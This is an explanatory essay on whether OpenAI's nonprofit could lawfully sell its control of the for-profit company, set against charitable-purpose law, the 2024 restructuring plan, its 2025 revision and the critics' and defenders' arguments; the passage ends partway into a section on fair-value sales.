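# Can OpenAI's Nonprofit Sell Its Control Over AGI? The Charitable-Purpose Argument and Its Critics

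## OpenAI's charitable purpose and the plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, is a commercial company controlled by a charity. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded the charity, OpenAI, Inc. ("the nonprofit"), in Delaware in December 2015 as a research laboratory. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a commercial business ("the company") to raise more money than donors would give. Both work towards artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the company and hold shares in it instead. Critics objected that a charity whose purpose concerns AGI cannot sell its control of an AGI developer, whatever the price.

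### What the purpose clause commits the nonprofit to

A Delaware charity states its purpose in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state. OpenAI has had two versions of this purpose clause. The first, dated 8 December 2015, appears in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's charity registry. It defined the nonprofit's specific purpose as "to provide funding for research, development and distribution" of AI technology. It also stated that the technology would benefit the public, that the nonprofit would seek to open-source it "when applicable", and that the nonprofit was "not organized for the private gain of any person".

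In April 2020 the nonprofit amended the clause to make its purpose "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The new text listed "conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research" as one way to pursue that purpose. The dispute is over this amended version, which remained in force through the 2025 restructuring.

The 2020 clause sets an outcome, that AGI should benefit everyone, and treats research as a route to it. It does not oblige OpenAI to build AGI. The OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, is consistent with that reading. It says OpenAI would try to build safe AGI itself, but would "also consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others" to do so. Its stop-and-assist clause promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and will help it. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open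 letter from law professors, former OpenAI employees and others to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, quotes Brockman making the same point in 2019: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

OpenAI's documents do not describe its purpose consistently. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, point out that the nonprofit's tax return for 2021 gave its mission as "to build general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits humanity", which makes building AI the aim. But a tax return does not amend a certificate of incorporation, and Delaware courts look beyond the certificate's plain words only where those words are ambiguous.

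The Charter gives a reason why control of the company that builds AGI matters so much, even if building AGI is only a means. It states that to be effective, OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. On this view, the laboratory is the nonprofit's main tool. OpenAI (2025) repeated the Charter's line in a letter to California's attorney general defending its restructuring.

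The clause also gives the other side some support. The phrase "and/or funding" lets the nonprofit pursue its purpose through grants alone, and the 2015 version mentioned only funding. (Aprill and colleagues omit the word "funding" when they quote the clause.) Neither version mentions control of a company.

### What charity law asks of the nonprofit

A charity has no owners, so nobody holds shares in the nonprofit or may take its surplus. Its purpose limits what it can do with all its assets. The 2015 certificate calls the nonprofit's property "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes. If the nonprofit dissolves, whatever remains after its debts must go to another tax-exempt nonprofit or to government for a public purpose. If it sells an asset, the proceeds must serve the same purpose the asset did. Charities can and do sell buildings, land and whole businesses, but a sale is more difficult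 to assess when the charity relies on the asset to do its work.

A board can change a charity's purpose, but it must follow the charity's bylaws and state law, which usually means notifying regulators. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a shorter article by Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, explains what happens to the charity's existing assets. They must stay charitable even if the purpose changes. Whether they must also serve the charity's particular purpose depends on the state and on the restrictions attached to them, and Delaware's case law treats a charity's general assets as devoted to that charity's own purposes. So it isn't enough to say that the money from a sale would fund schools, clinics or other charitable work, because OpenAI's certificate is about AGI.

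People on all sides of the dispute use the phrase "charitable trust", which has two senses. In the strict sense, trustees hold property for a purpose that a donor has fixed. They must meet exacting standards and generally need a court's permission to change the purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit is a corporation, so it owns its property itself, and its directors work under the more forgiving rules of corporate law and can amend the certificate of incorporation. Lawyers apply the phrase to OpenAI in a looser sense, meaning only that the corporation must use its property for its charitable purpose.

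Directors of a charity owe two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and decide with reasonable prudence, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the charity ahead of their own interests and anyone else's. These duties serve the charity's purpose, whereas in an ordinary business they serve the corporation and its shareholders. *Not for Private Gain* relies on a 1991 decision of the Delaware Supreme Court, *Oberly v. Kirby*, under which those who control a charitable foundation have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Selling control at full price would protect the value of the assets but would not necessarily advance the goals.

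Enforcement falls to the state because the nonprofit has no shareholders to sue its directors and its beneficiaries are humanity at large. As Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot* explains, letting any member of the public sue a charity would cause chaos, and donors normally lose the right to sue once they have given, unless the charity made them a binding promise about how it would use the gift. Most states therefore have the attorney general, their chief law officer, act for the public. OpenAI answers to Delaware's attorney general because the nonprofit incorporated there, and to California's because it operates and holds assets there. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI recites the statute behind California's authority, which covers charities from other states that do business in California.

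The doctrine of *cy pres*, from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible", also comes up often. It allows a court to redirect charitable assets when their original purpose has become impossible or impracticable. For example, a fund for patients with a disease that no longer exists might go to patients with a related one. The doctrine applies only when the original purpose has failed, and nobody in this dispute argues that the nonprofit's has. OpenAI presented its plan as a better way of pursuing the same mission, so the plan has to be justified on that basis.

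### The 2019 structure

The nonprofit was initially funded by donations. OpenAI (2024), in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, puts them at $137 million in cash, plus computing credits and discounts. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that progress required far more computing power than donors would pay for, and estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion. They wanted to raise money from investors without adopting investors' priorities, so they created a new structure.

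1. *The nonprofit manages the company.* Investors and employees put their money and work into a limited partnership, OpenAI LP. In such a partnership the general partner runs the business and the limited partners have no part in management. The general partner was a small company that the nonprofit owned outright. That same small company managed a further subsidiary in which Microsoft later took a minority stake, so the nonprofit's board stood at the top of both.

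2. *Investors' returns have a ceiling.* OpenAI set the cap for its first round at 100 times the amount invested, with lower caps for later investors. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

3. *Everything above the caps goes to the nonprofit.* At a company of ordinary success this would be worth nothing, because no investor would reach the ceiling. OpenAI's founders had a different case in mind. If AGI produced wealth on the scale they expected, most of it would lie above the caps.

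4. *AGI stays with the nonprofit.* Microsoft's licence covered OpenAI's present and future technology but stopped short of AGI, and the nonprofit's board decided what counted as AGI. Altman told the US Congress in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern".

5. *Investors sign up to the mission's priority.* Their paperwork opened with a purple box warning that the general partner's duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. The company "may never make a profit", ran another passage, and it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

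OpenAI added conflict-of-interest rules that allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold a financial stake in the partnership. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

Aprill and colleagues, who reviewed the documents as tax and nonprofit lawyers, conclude that OpenAI took more precautions than tax law required. But they caution that even the best-drafted structure achieves nothing unless the directors do their duty. The board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023 showed this weakness.

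Under this arrangement, the nonprofit had both the power to direct the company, through the general partner, and a claim on the company's profits above the caps. Shares can replace the claim on profits fairly naturally, but critics and defenders of a sale disagree about whether they can replace the power to direct the company.

### The December 2024 plan

OpenAI published its proposal on 27 December 2024. The company would become a Delaware public benefit corporation, or PBC, with ordinary shares and OpenAI's mission as its stated public benefit. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the company for shares in the PBC, at a valuation set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work "in sectors such as health care, education, and science". OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would be "one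 of the best resourced non-profits in history".

The announcement does not explicitly state that the nonprofit would lose control, but the division of labour it describes strongly implies this. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that the original proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business. The shares were to replace the nonprofit's existing financial interest, and OpenAI did not put a price on control.

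A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate. The nonprofit's directors, by contrast, must put the mission first even if the company never earns anything. Only shareholders can sue a PBC's directors for striking the wrong balance, and *Not for Private Gain* objects that they have a financial reason to push directors towards profit. A PBC can still take safety seriously, and Anthropic, a rival known for doing so, is one. But the law no longer requires directors to put the mission above everything else unless the company writes that requirement into its certificate.

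OpenAI justified the change mainly by its need for capital. The company wrote that investors were willing to back it but, at the sums now involved, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. *Not for Private Gain* answers that the board could already consider investors' interests when this served the charitable purpose, but could not favour them at the purpose's expense.

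Investors had meanwhile attached conditions to their money. According to *Understanding AI*, $6.6 billion raised in the autumn of 2024 would turn into debt if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. The Japanese investor SoftBank could cut the $30 billion it pledged in the spring of 2025 by $10 billion if the conversion was not complete by the end of the year. The need for capital was therefore real, but ending the nonprofit's control may not have been necessary to meet it. Investors' stated complaint was about the unfamiliar capped-profit shares, which OpenAI could in principle have replaced without ending that control.

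### From the reversal to the postponed listing

On 5 May 2025, after discussions with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The company would still become a PBC and replace its capped returns with ordinary stock. The critics were only partly satisfied. In a second letter, Not for Private Gain argued that the PBC's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the new company's certificate gave them one.

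OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after the two attorneys general agreed, on conditions, not to object. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, then held about 26% of the PBC's shares, plus a special Class N stock that lets it appoint the PBC's directors. The sale that critics had fought did not take place, but it remains possible because OpenAI's agreement with California lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to give up the Class N stock.

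During 2026 OpenAI prepared to list its shares on the stock market. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reports that on 11 September Altman ruled out a listing that year, telling *Fortune* that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public". At the start of December OpenAI was still private and planned to list at some point in 2027, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. Forlini also cites a report that the company expected to burn through $45 billion in 2026 alone, more than four times what its leaders in 2019 thought it would cost to build AGI.

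## The case that no price can replace control

On 17 April 2025, a group of lawyers, economists, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees sent a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the 2024 plan. They published it six days later as *Not for Private Gain*. According to Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*, the main drafters were Page Hedley, a lawyer who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. More than 30 people signed, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz.

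Some opponents of the plan mainly wanted a better price. Earlier that month, a coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits had petitioned the state's attorney general to make sure OpenAI's nonprofit was adequately compensated. Hedley and the other signatories wanted the sale stopped however much the nonprofit received, and their letter made the legal case that no sum could make up for the loss of control. Rob Wiblin, host of the podcast 80,000 Hours, had already asked the nonprofit-law specialist Rose Chan Loui in November 2024 whether any sum could. She doubted it: "It's not a numerical amount. It's a position that is rare."

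### The argument step by step

The signatories do not number their premises, but their reasoning has four steps.

1. *A legal premise.* A charity must use its assets for the particular purpose for which it holds them. Another good cause will not do, even if the public would gain from it.

2. *A legal premise about OpenAI's certificate.* The nonprofit's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so its purpose concerns how people develop and govern AGI.

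3. *A factual premise.* Control of a leading AGI developer serves that purpose better than anything the nonprofit could buy with the proceeds of a sale.

4. *A legal premise and the conclusion.* Directors of a charity with a limited purpose may not approve a deal that threatens the purpose. Selling control would threaten it, so directors who sold would breach their duty at any price.

Courts usually defer to disinterested directors who approve a deal in good faith, and under that approach the argument would show only that selling control is unwise. The signatories read *Oberly v. Kirby* as setting a stricter rule, under which a deal that poses "a clear threat to the charitable purpose" does not bind the charity, even if disinterested directors have approved it. A board with a serious case that the sale would help the purpose could still deny that it poses a clear threat.

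Everyone agrees that the nonprofit must serve its purpose, but what that purpose covers is disputed. The letter quotes the clause about AGI benefiting humanity but omits the words that follow, which mention funding research. Another passage, quoted in an article by Chan Loui on the dispute, lets the nonprofit support "related educational, economic, and safety policy research and initiatives". That wording easily covers grants for AGI safety, though general grants to hospitals would be hard to justify under it. The legal premises therefore do not rule out a sale whose proceeds would pay for work on AGI. To rule that out, the signatories also need the factual claim that control does more good than the money would.

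They give that claim little support. They concede that "in principle" a charity could use money to gain influence over AGI, but they say that the nonprofit could no longer buy as much influence as it already had. This is a judgement about the AI industry in 2025, and it could be wrong or go out of date. Wiblin had given more of a reason in his interview with Chan Loui. He argued that a board that controls OpenAI can insist on taking part in the main decisions, whereas foundations that have tried to influence AI from outside have struggled to give away more than a few billion dollars because there were too few useful projects outside the companies.

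The reporter who broke the story for Obsolete suggested that $150 billion might be enough to make up for losing control. If OpenAI slowed down for the sake of safety, its rivals could overtake it, so a truly independent nonprofit with that much money might achieve more by lobbying for binding safeguards on every developer, at home and abroad. The reporter acknowledged that this might sound far-fetched, and OpenAI had proposed nothing like it. Still, the example shows that "no price" is a prediction about what money can do, and reading the certificate can't settle whether it is true.

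### Why the signatories set fair market value aside

When an ordinary business sells a subsidiary for fair market value, its shareholders are no worse off, because they held the subsidiary for the money it could make and the price compensates them for that. The signatories argue that this test doesn't suit the nonprofit, whose directors must compare how well it could pursue its purpose before and after the sale. A fair price is enough only if the money would serve that purpose as well as control did, which is why the signatories call fair market value "not the core question".

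A former OpenAI employee had told Obsolete much the same earlier that month, and wanted the subject of market value "taken off the table". Michael Dorff, a corporate-law scholar at UCLA who signed the letter, told the newsletter he could not see any sum that would leave the nonprofit better able to pursue its mission.

Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago economist and another signatory, gives a reason to distrust a high price. In Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), he points out that OpenAI's investors could already make up to 100 times their money. He infers that the nonprofit's control constrains them only when it blocks something very profitable that would be bad for humanity. If so, a buyer who pays a premium for control is paying to make the decisions that the charity exists to prevent, and a larger premium should worry the charity more.

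That inference is hasty, because investors might also pay to avoid delay, unfamiliar paperwork or a repeat of the November 2023 boardroom crisis, and avoiding these need not harm anyone. But Zingales does show that the price a buyer would offer measures what control is worth to the buyer. A charity that would use control to turn down profits could value it quite differently.

The signatories also object to the terms OpenAI offered. OpenAI had put no price on control, so the nonprofit might receive nothing for it. The plan also did not mention spending the proceeds on AGI. And the nonprofit did not have to give up control in order to make grants, since it had already granted more than $10 million in its 2020 fiscal year and about $2.6 million in 2023. These are good objections to the 2024 plan, but they do not show that every sale would be wrong, because OpenAI could have met most of them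 by paying a premium and dedicating the money to AGI safety.

### The six safeguards

The letter compares six safeguards of the existing structure with the 2024 plan to show what the nonprofit would lose. Most of them come from Altman's May 2023 testimony to Congress, where he said OpenAI's unusual structure kept it focused on its mission. The signatories ask what had changed by late 2024 to make these protections obstacles.

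| Safeguard | Existing structure | 2024 plan, as the signatories saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Yes | No |
| Leaders have a duty to advance the purpose, which the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the rest | Yes | Reportedly no |
| A majority of the board is independent | Yes | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit, for humanity's benefit | Yes | No, unless OpenAI arranged otherwise |
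| OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and assist it | Yes | Unknown |

The table is more tentative than the letter's claim that the plan would remove "most, if not all" of the safeguards. The signatories were sure of only two losses: the priority of the purpose over profit and the duty that the attorneys general could enforce. OpenAI had said too little about the other safeguards for them to be sure.

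Those two safeguards also depend most directly on control. While the nonprofit ran the company, an attorney general could influence the company's conduct by holding the nonprofit's directors to their duty. After a sale, the attorney general would supervise a foundation that owned some shares. No payment to the nonprofit would restore the earlier power, because that power belongs to the state and protects the public.

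Who would own AGI also depends on who controls OpenAI. The signatories say that if OpenAI built AGI, the nonprofit might, for example, subsidise access to it or hand it to a government body. They presume that under the 2024 plan, AGI would have belonged to the new company and its investors.

The other three safeguards could be kept after a sale or lost without one. Altman defended the profit cap in 2021 by arguing that the makers of very powerful AI should not have an incentive to maximise profit indefinitely, so the cap was meant to affect how OpenAI behaved as well as who got the money. But in May 2025, Chan Loui said in 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?* that trading the cap away was "not a bad deal" if the nonprofit kept control of its charitable purpose and could still put safety ahead of profit.

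The board's independence was already doubtful, because OpenAI judged it only by whether directors held equity in OpenAI. Obsolete found that at least seven of the ten directors OpenAI listed as independent, or their spouses, had significant investments in companies that did business with OpenAI. Chan Loui also doubted that OpenAI would ever keep its promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it.

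Another difficulty comes from the letter's own evidence. The letter cites reports that OpenAI had cut back its safety testing, failed to give a safety team the 20% of computing power it had promised, and pressed departing staff into restrictive non-disparagement agreements. All of this happened while the nonprofit was in control, so someone might reasonably conclude that its control was not achieving much.

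The signatories reply in a footnote that the existing structure at least contains an enforceable commitment, and that the remedy for a breach is to enforce it. They asked the attorneys general to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's restructuring decision, and to ensure the board had its own staff, budget and reliable information. The case for keeping control therefore rests more on what a determined board or attorney general could do with it than on what the board had done by April 2025.

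The signatories can use the same record against OpenAI's main defence, that it needed a conventional structure to keep up with its competitors. Keeping up serves the charitable purpose only if humanity is better off when OpenAI reaches AGI before the others. OpenAI differed from those competitors mainly in being controlled by a nonprofit with a duty to put humanity first, and the 2024 plan would have ended that control. OpenAI would then have needed another reason why humanity would be better off if it got there first.

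### Selling the Manhattan Project in 1943

The letter's section on price ends with a comparison to a hypothetical nonprofit whose mission is to see that nuclear technology develops safely and benefits humanity. The nonprofit controls the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 1943 it sells that control to a for-profit company to pursue other charitable work.

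The former employee who spoke to Obsolete had used an earlier version, which asks only how much money the nonprofit should accept. That version is a better test of the claim that money cannot replace control, because it leaves the nonprofit free to spend the money on nuclear safety. In the letter's version, the nonprofit also abandons nuclear technology for other causes, which would be improper regardless of what it sold or the price it received.

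Even in that form, the comparison has some force. In 1943, two years before the first bomb, probably no grant could have given an outsider as much say over the bomb as running the project would have. Control may be worth most to a charity shortly before the technology arrives, when money has little time to have an effect.

Whether OpenAI was in that position in 2025 depends partly on how close AGI was. The signatories rely on OpenAI's own forecasts, including Altman's remark that someone would probably develop AGI during the presidential term about to begin. If he was right, a foundation would have had only a few years to use its shares to gain influence. With several decades, it could have paid for research, trained experts and helped shape regulation, and the choice between money and control would have been much closer.

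The comparison with the Manhattan Project also assumes that AGI depends on the project for sale. The Manhattan Project had no American competitor, but OpenAI has several. The journalist Bethany McLean makes this objection to Zingales and Chan Loui in Chicago Booth Review, arguing that AGI development would continue without OpenAI, whose disappearance "would be a blip". Control of OpenAI lets the nonprofit decide how one developer behaves, but not how humanity gets AGI.

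The Charter's stop-and-assist clause gives the signatories a partial answer. A nonprofit that controls OpenAI could offer the company's computing power, staff and intellectual property to another American developer or to the US government, which a foundation with a minority of the shares could not do. Control therefore remains useful despite competition, though for a different purpose. But a board would have to be willing to make that offer against the wishes of investors and employees, and the Manhattan Project comparison doesn't make that seem any more likely.

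### Chan Loui's argument about purpose

Chan Loui, who runs UCLA's centre for philanthropy and nonprofits and co-wrote *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, reaches a similar conclusion without having to compare control with money. She distinguishes a charity's purpose from its activities. A literacy charity that closes its evening classes and starts printing textbooks has changed its activities, but if it starts repairing roads, it has changed its purpose. She argues that a change of purpose needs a court's approval, at least for assets the charity already holds, and that the attorney general must take part in the case.

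As she understands OpenAI's position, the 2024 plan changed only the nonprofit's activities, because it would still benefit humanity by spending its share of the profits. She thinks this would be plausible for a nonprofit with a general charitable purpose. But she argues that this nonprofit's purpose is tied to control of the company, that its "primary activity is to oversee the company's development of AGI", and that becoming a grant-maker for health care, education and science would change its purpose. She adds, in 80,000 Hours' *Elon tries to crash OpenAI's party*, that many charities' certificates make such a change easier with a catch-all clause allowing any lawful charitable purpose, which OpenAI's certificate lacks.

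A court would apply the *cy pres* doctrine, which on Chan Loui's account covers a purpose that has become impracticable, illegal, or wasteful because the charity has more assets than it needs. She thinks OpenAI could argue only that its purpose was impracticable, since investors would not fund AGI while the nonprofit remained in charge. She replies that this confuses the purpose with building AGI. The nonprofit could pursue its purpose through slower and more careful development, even if OpenAI was not the first to build AGI. Even if a court accepted OpenAI's argument, general philanthropy would not be a close enough substitute for the original purpose.

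This argument rests on weaker assumptions than the letter's, because the nonprofit would need permission to change its purpose even if $150 billion would do a great deal of good. But it doesn't rule out a sale, since a court could give that permission. Chan Loui herself has discussed terms on which the nonprofit might give up control of the company.

Chan Loui's argument is weakest where it moves from the nonprofit's activity to its purpose. For more than three years after its founding, the nonprofit had no commercial company to oversee, and its certificate has never mentioned controlling one. If the nonprofit sold control and spent the money on AGI safety research, it could cite the certificate's language on funding. The argument is therefore much stronger against the plan OpenAI announced than it would be against a sale whose proceeds paid for work on AGI.

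The timing of the 2020 amendment gives this argument some support, because the nonprofit adopted its present purpose clause after it had created the company. Chan Loui writes in Chicago Booth Review that she once asked someone why OpenAI had made the wording so much more specific. The person said the change was deliberate and followed incidents in which OpenAI had taken risks. She does not identify the person, so this is slight evidence, but it suggests that OpenAI meant the clause to restrain the company.

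### What former employees told the court

Six days before Hedley and the others wrote to the attorneys general, twelve former OpenAI employees tried to make a related case in court. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who also signed the letter, asked the federal judge in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI to accept their *amicus* brief, a submission by people who are not parties to a case. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025) quotes their central claim, that a nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission" by agreeing to give up its controlling role.

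Much of the brief concerns recruitment. The group, who had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, told the court that the nonprofit structure had been a critical condition of their involvement. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports their claim that OpenAI used nonprofit control to attract people who worried about AI safety, some of whom turned down offers from Google and Anthropic. They also argued that a company controlled by shareholders could not credibly promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it, because the shareholders would have an incentive to race ahead and perhaps cut corners on safety.

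According to Chan Loui in Chicago Booth Review, Brockman offered jobs to ten AI researchers at far lower salaries than Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted. Zingales compares the pay they gave up to a donation. If that is right, OpenAI received something valuable in return for its promise of nonprofit control, and selling that control would break a bargain after the researchers had already kept their side. This makes a sale look unfair, but it does not show that control would do more for humanity than money, and a promise to staff is not part of OpenAI's certificate of incorporation.

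One of the twelve, Todor Markov, said in a separate declaration that he had come to see the Charter as a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic people while providing "no real check" on OpenAI's growth. This complicates the brief's argument, because if the nonprofit's principles never restrained the company, it is less clear what the public would lose in a sale. The brief is easier to defend as an argument that OpenAI should start keeping its promise than as evidence that the company had been keeping it.

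Markov had interests on both sides. He worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, reports that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity, which he expected to lose value if Musk won. OpenAI told Goldman that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same, but it did not address control, the employees' main concern. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, later refused to accept the brief, finding that it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues then before her.

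### How far the argument reaches

Not for Private Gain rests its case on what OpenAI in particular had done, and says in a footnote that it does not claim a commercial firm could never build AGI responsibly. OpenAI wrote a higher standard into its certificate, restated it in public and repeatedly benefited from being a charity. Not for Private Gain argues that OpenAI should not be able to drop its charitable structure under the pressure that structure was meant to withstand. The argument therefore gives no reason to object to Google or Anthropic, which no charity controls.

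The argument also does not require the nonprofit to keep control forever. If a government body or a more careful developer would serve the nonprofit's purpose better with OpenAI's technology, the same reasoning would favour handing it over, even for free. The signatories object to accepting money in place of control because they think money would do less for that purpose.

They applied the same reasoning after OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, asking how much control it would really have. As the company's sole manager, the nonprofit had day-to-day powers such as firing executives, but they warned that it would not have comprehensive control over a PBC. *Group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring raises concerns about new revamp plan* (Tong, 2025) reports that this worried them because the attorneys general can act on the company only through the nonprofit's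 authority.

When OpenAI completed the restructuring that autumn, Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission", but also "a substantial improvement" on the original plan. The main improvement was a requirement that the PBC's directors put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests in decisions about safety and security. The group had rejected every price for control, but it gave some credit for this binding rule because such a rule can serve part of the same purpose as control.

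## The case that cash or shares can satisfy the duty

OpenAI argued for its 2024 plan by saying that the company needed ordinary shares to keep up with the hundreds of billions of dollars that large companies were putting into AI, and that the company's success would then pay for the nonprofit's work. OpenAI complained that the existing structure did not enable the nonprofit "to easily do more than control the for-profit". It did not present the plan as a sale of control at a fair price.

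Bret Taylor, who chaired the nonprofit's board, promised that under any deal the nonprofit would receive "full value for its current stake" and have "an enhanced ability to pursue its mission" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). With the second promise, he accepted the critics' standard that a deal must leave the nonprofit better able to serve its purpose. If Taylor meant it, much of the disagreement is about whether shares and cash would do that.

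*OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post based on the account of someone who had studied the deal from outside, shows how an exchange could leave the nonprofit richer. Suppose the company is worth $30 billion under nonprofit control, because that control makes investors nervous, but would be worth $100 billion without it. A new company offers the nonprofit 40% of its shares in return for the whole business. The nonprofit gives up something worth $30 billion and receives shares worth $40 billion. With these invented figures, the nonprofit gains from any offer above 30%.

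The gain comes from removing a board that can put humanity ahead of investors. Removing it counts as pure profit because the calculation includes the board's control only as something that lowers the share price.

Ordinary shares would also have been worth something even if AGI came late or earned only ordinary profits, unlike the nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps. The open letter Not For Private Gain replies that the promised wealth would come from the nonprofit's existing stake, not from anything new in the plan. That describes the announcement fairly, but it gives too little weight to the difference between a remote claim and shares that the nonprofit could sell.

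The nonprofit would also have lost the most from the exchange if AGI produced enormous wealth, which was the case its founders cared about. The blogger thezvi made a similar complaint in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* about the 2025 recapitalization, in which the nonprofit swapped what thezvi calls the bulk of the profit interests for about 26% of the shares.

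### Funding research and sharing its benefits

Defenders of an exchange can point out that the certificate of incorporation mentions both funding and conducting research, and does not rank conducting it above funding it. The text that Chan Loui reproduces also lets the nonprofit support "efforts to safely develop and distribute such technology and its associated benefits". A foundation that paid for poor hospitals to use AI in diagnosis would be distributing those benefits.

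On this reading, controlling the company is only a method the nonprofit adopted in 2019, and the board may choose another. Chan Loui attributes this argument about activities and purpose to OpenAI, though she says only that it "appears to be" the company's position. OpenAI doesn't put it in quite those terms in its announcement, but it wrote something similar there about the 2019 restructuring: "The words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

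In the announcement, OpenAI also wrote that it had learned to see the mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system". This strengthens the argument, because if AGI arrives as a series of products, the work of sharing its benefits begins now and costs money. OpenAI counted its early products as the start of that work, noting that more than 300 million people used ChatGPT each week by December 2024, most of them without paying.

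In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*, Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz reply that a nonprofit may abandon its purposes "only under extraordinary circumstances", which they say do not exist here. Their reply answers the argument only if control is part of the nonprofit's purpose and not just a means of achieving it.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post makes a narrower reply, that it would be a stretch to say money benefits humanity in the required sense merely because AI earned it. The foundation's projects would probably have to involve AI in some way. This view allows the exchange but restricts how the nonprofit could use the proceeds, and it counts against the general charitable work that OpenAI announced.

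Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, raised a more serious difficulty the day after the announcement. He worried that a well-funded nonprofit would give the company too much freedom to turn into a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He argued that decisions about the products themselves, such as pricing and safety measures, also had to serve the mission.

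Given Brundage's point, OpenAI's "continuous objective" is a reason to oppose the plan. If AI reaches people through a stream of products, the decisions that matter most to the mission are largely product decisions, which the company makes. A foundation that buys a hospital a subscription to a model still can't decide how long the developer tests that model before releasing it.

### The directors' choice of means

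Even if control serves the purpose well, the board might be entitled to conclude that something else would serve it better. The certificate sets a goal and lets the directors choose how to pursue it. Frazier (2025), who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, writes in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* that such a broad mission could presumably include "any number of activities, investments, and structures".

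Astral Codex Ten applies the same idea to selling, saying that a nonprofit may sell stock in a business it owns if it can argue that having the money now would serve its purpose better than keeping the stock. The post adds that attorneys general try not to second-guess boards and step in only against clear fraud. A board with no financial stake in the deal could therefore take advice, record its reasons, choose the money and expect the decision to stand.

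Frazier does not go that far. He leaves it to the attorneys general to decide whether OpenAI's plans fit its mission, and he warns that the plans may not. The attorneys general were also less deferential than the Astral Codex Ten post predicted, since OpenAI abandoned its plan after discussions with them. Even that post suggests that if the board simply kept selling shares until it found it had lost its majority, the directors could be in trouble for giving up something so closely related to the mission without good reason.

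The board also had to explain why it had changed its mind. Not for Private Gain quotes an online comment from March 2019 in which Greg Brockman responded to a question about why OpenAI had not become a public benefit corporation. He answered that OpenAI "needed to custom-write rules", including a fiduciary duty to the Charter and "Full control to OpenAI Nonprofit". Five years later, OpenAI proposed using a public benefit corporation, the legal form he had described as inadequate.

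Boards may change their minds, and the cost of AI had risen enormously. But courts defer to directors because they expect directors to have considered the question. Not for Private Gain asked the attorneys general to find out what analyses the board had done, which alternatives it had compared, and whether any director stood to receive shares in the new company. In its announcement, OpenAI explained why the company needed capital but not why AGI would be more likely to benefit humanity once the nonprofit stopped directing the company, which was the judgement the board would have needed courts to defer to.

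### Ordinary sales at fair value

The law normally guards against bad sales of charity property through checks on the price and the process. Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, set out the rules in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* (2024). Strictly speaking, a charity can never become a business and can only sell its assets to one.

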